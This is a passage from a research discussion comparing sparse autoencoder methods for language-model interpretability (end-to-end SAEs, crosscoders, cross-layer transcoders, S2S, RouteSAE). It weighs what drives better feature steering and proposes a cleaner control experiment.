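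These end-to-end SAEs have only moderately concentrated links between layers. Kaneko and colleagues found that crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders both have a higher Top-5 ratio on all eight models. Yet end-to-end SAEs steer better than crosscoders in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task (the exceptions are sentiment on GPT-2 Large and truthfulness on Llama-3.2-1B) and better than cross-layer transcoders in all 16. The crosscoders' score may come partly from their design, since they use one list of features for all layers. Even so, these results suggest that concentrated links are not the main cause of good steering.

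Output divergence predicts the steering ranking better. It puts the seven baselines on GPT-2 Small in the same order as steering does, except that TopK SAEs and transcoders swap places. Seven methods are too few to establish a rule, and the Top-5 ratio also roughly follows steering. But S2S trains its last layer on the output and passes that training signal back to earlier layers, so it shares the property that distinguishes end-to-end SAEs.

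Training S2S with the same two phases but a forward order in the second gives similar evidence. This version never steered better than end-to-end SAEs, and tied with them in one of 16 combinations. On GPT-2 Small, truthfulness fell from 0.347 to 0.300. The sparse target alone is therefore not enough to produce the advantage. The forward order weakens the output's influence on earlier layers, but it probably also reduces correspondence, because it leaves each layer matched to an outdated version of the next. Kaneko and colleagues report no Top-5 ratios for this version.

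Training SAEs on the model's output doesn't guarantee stable features. Braun and colleagues found that plain end-to-end SAEs learned quite different features with different seeds, and that their reconstructions led to similar outputs but different activations in the later layers. Adding a loss that keeps later layers close to their original values made the features reproducible, with only about 37 active features per token. S2S may have a similar effect, because it ties every layer to the next layer's features on real text. If so, correspondence between layers would be valuable even if it doesn't improve steering.

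The shared-encoder baseline is a limited test of whether layers can share features. It uses one encoder for every layer, so the features have the same numbers throughout, but gives each layer its own decoder. It had the lowest Top-5 ratio and the worst steering, and Kaneko and colleagues conclude that shared numbering doesn't create meaningful links. But drift is a problem for a single encoder, as it was for the multi-layer SAE, and on GPT-2 Large this one has 20,480 features for all 36 layers, while the other SAEs have that many for each layer. RouteSAE, by Shi and colleagues, suggests that sharing doesn't have to fail. It also shares a dictionary between layers, but encodes only one layer for each input, and it disturbed the output less than an SAE trained on a single layer.

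The dense-target control differs from S2S only in what the earlier layers predict. Kaneko and colleagues give no steering scores for it, but even with those scores, the comparison would not isolate the effect of correspondence. When the target is the model's own vector, no layer's training depends on the next layer's dictionary, so the control removes both the correspondence and the backward influence of the output.

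A better control would keep the sparse targets and the backward order but train the last layer's features to reconstruct that layer's vector instead of the model's output. The links between layers should stay concentrated, but the features at the end of the chain would no longer be learned for their effect on the model's predictions. Correspondence between layers would be a plausible cause of the gain if this version steered as well as the full method. If it did no better than the dense-target control, the gain would have come from training on the output.
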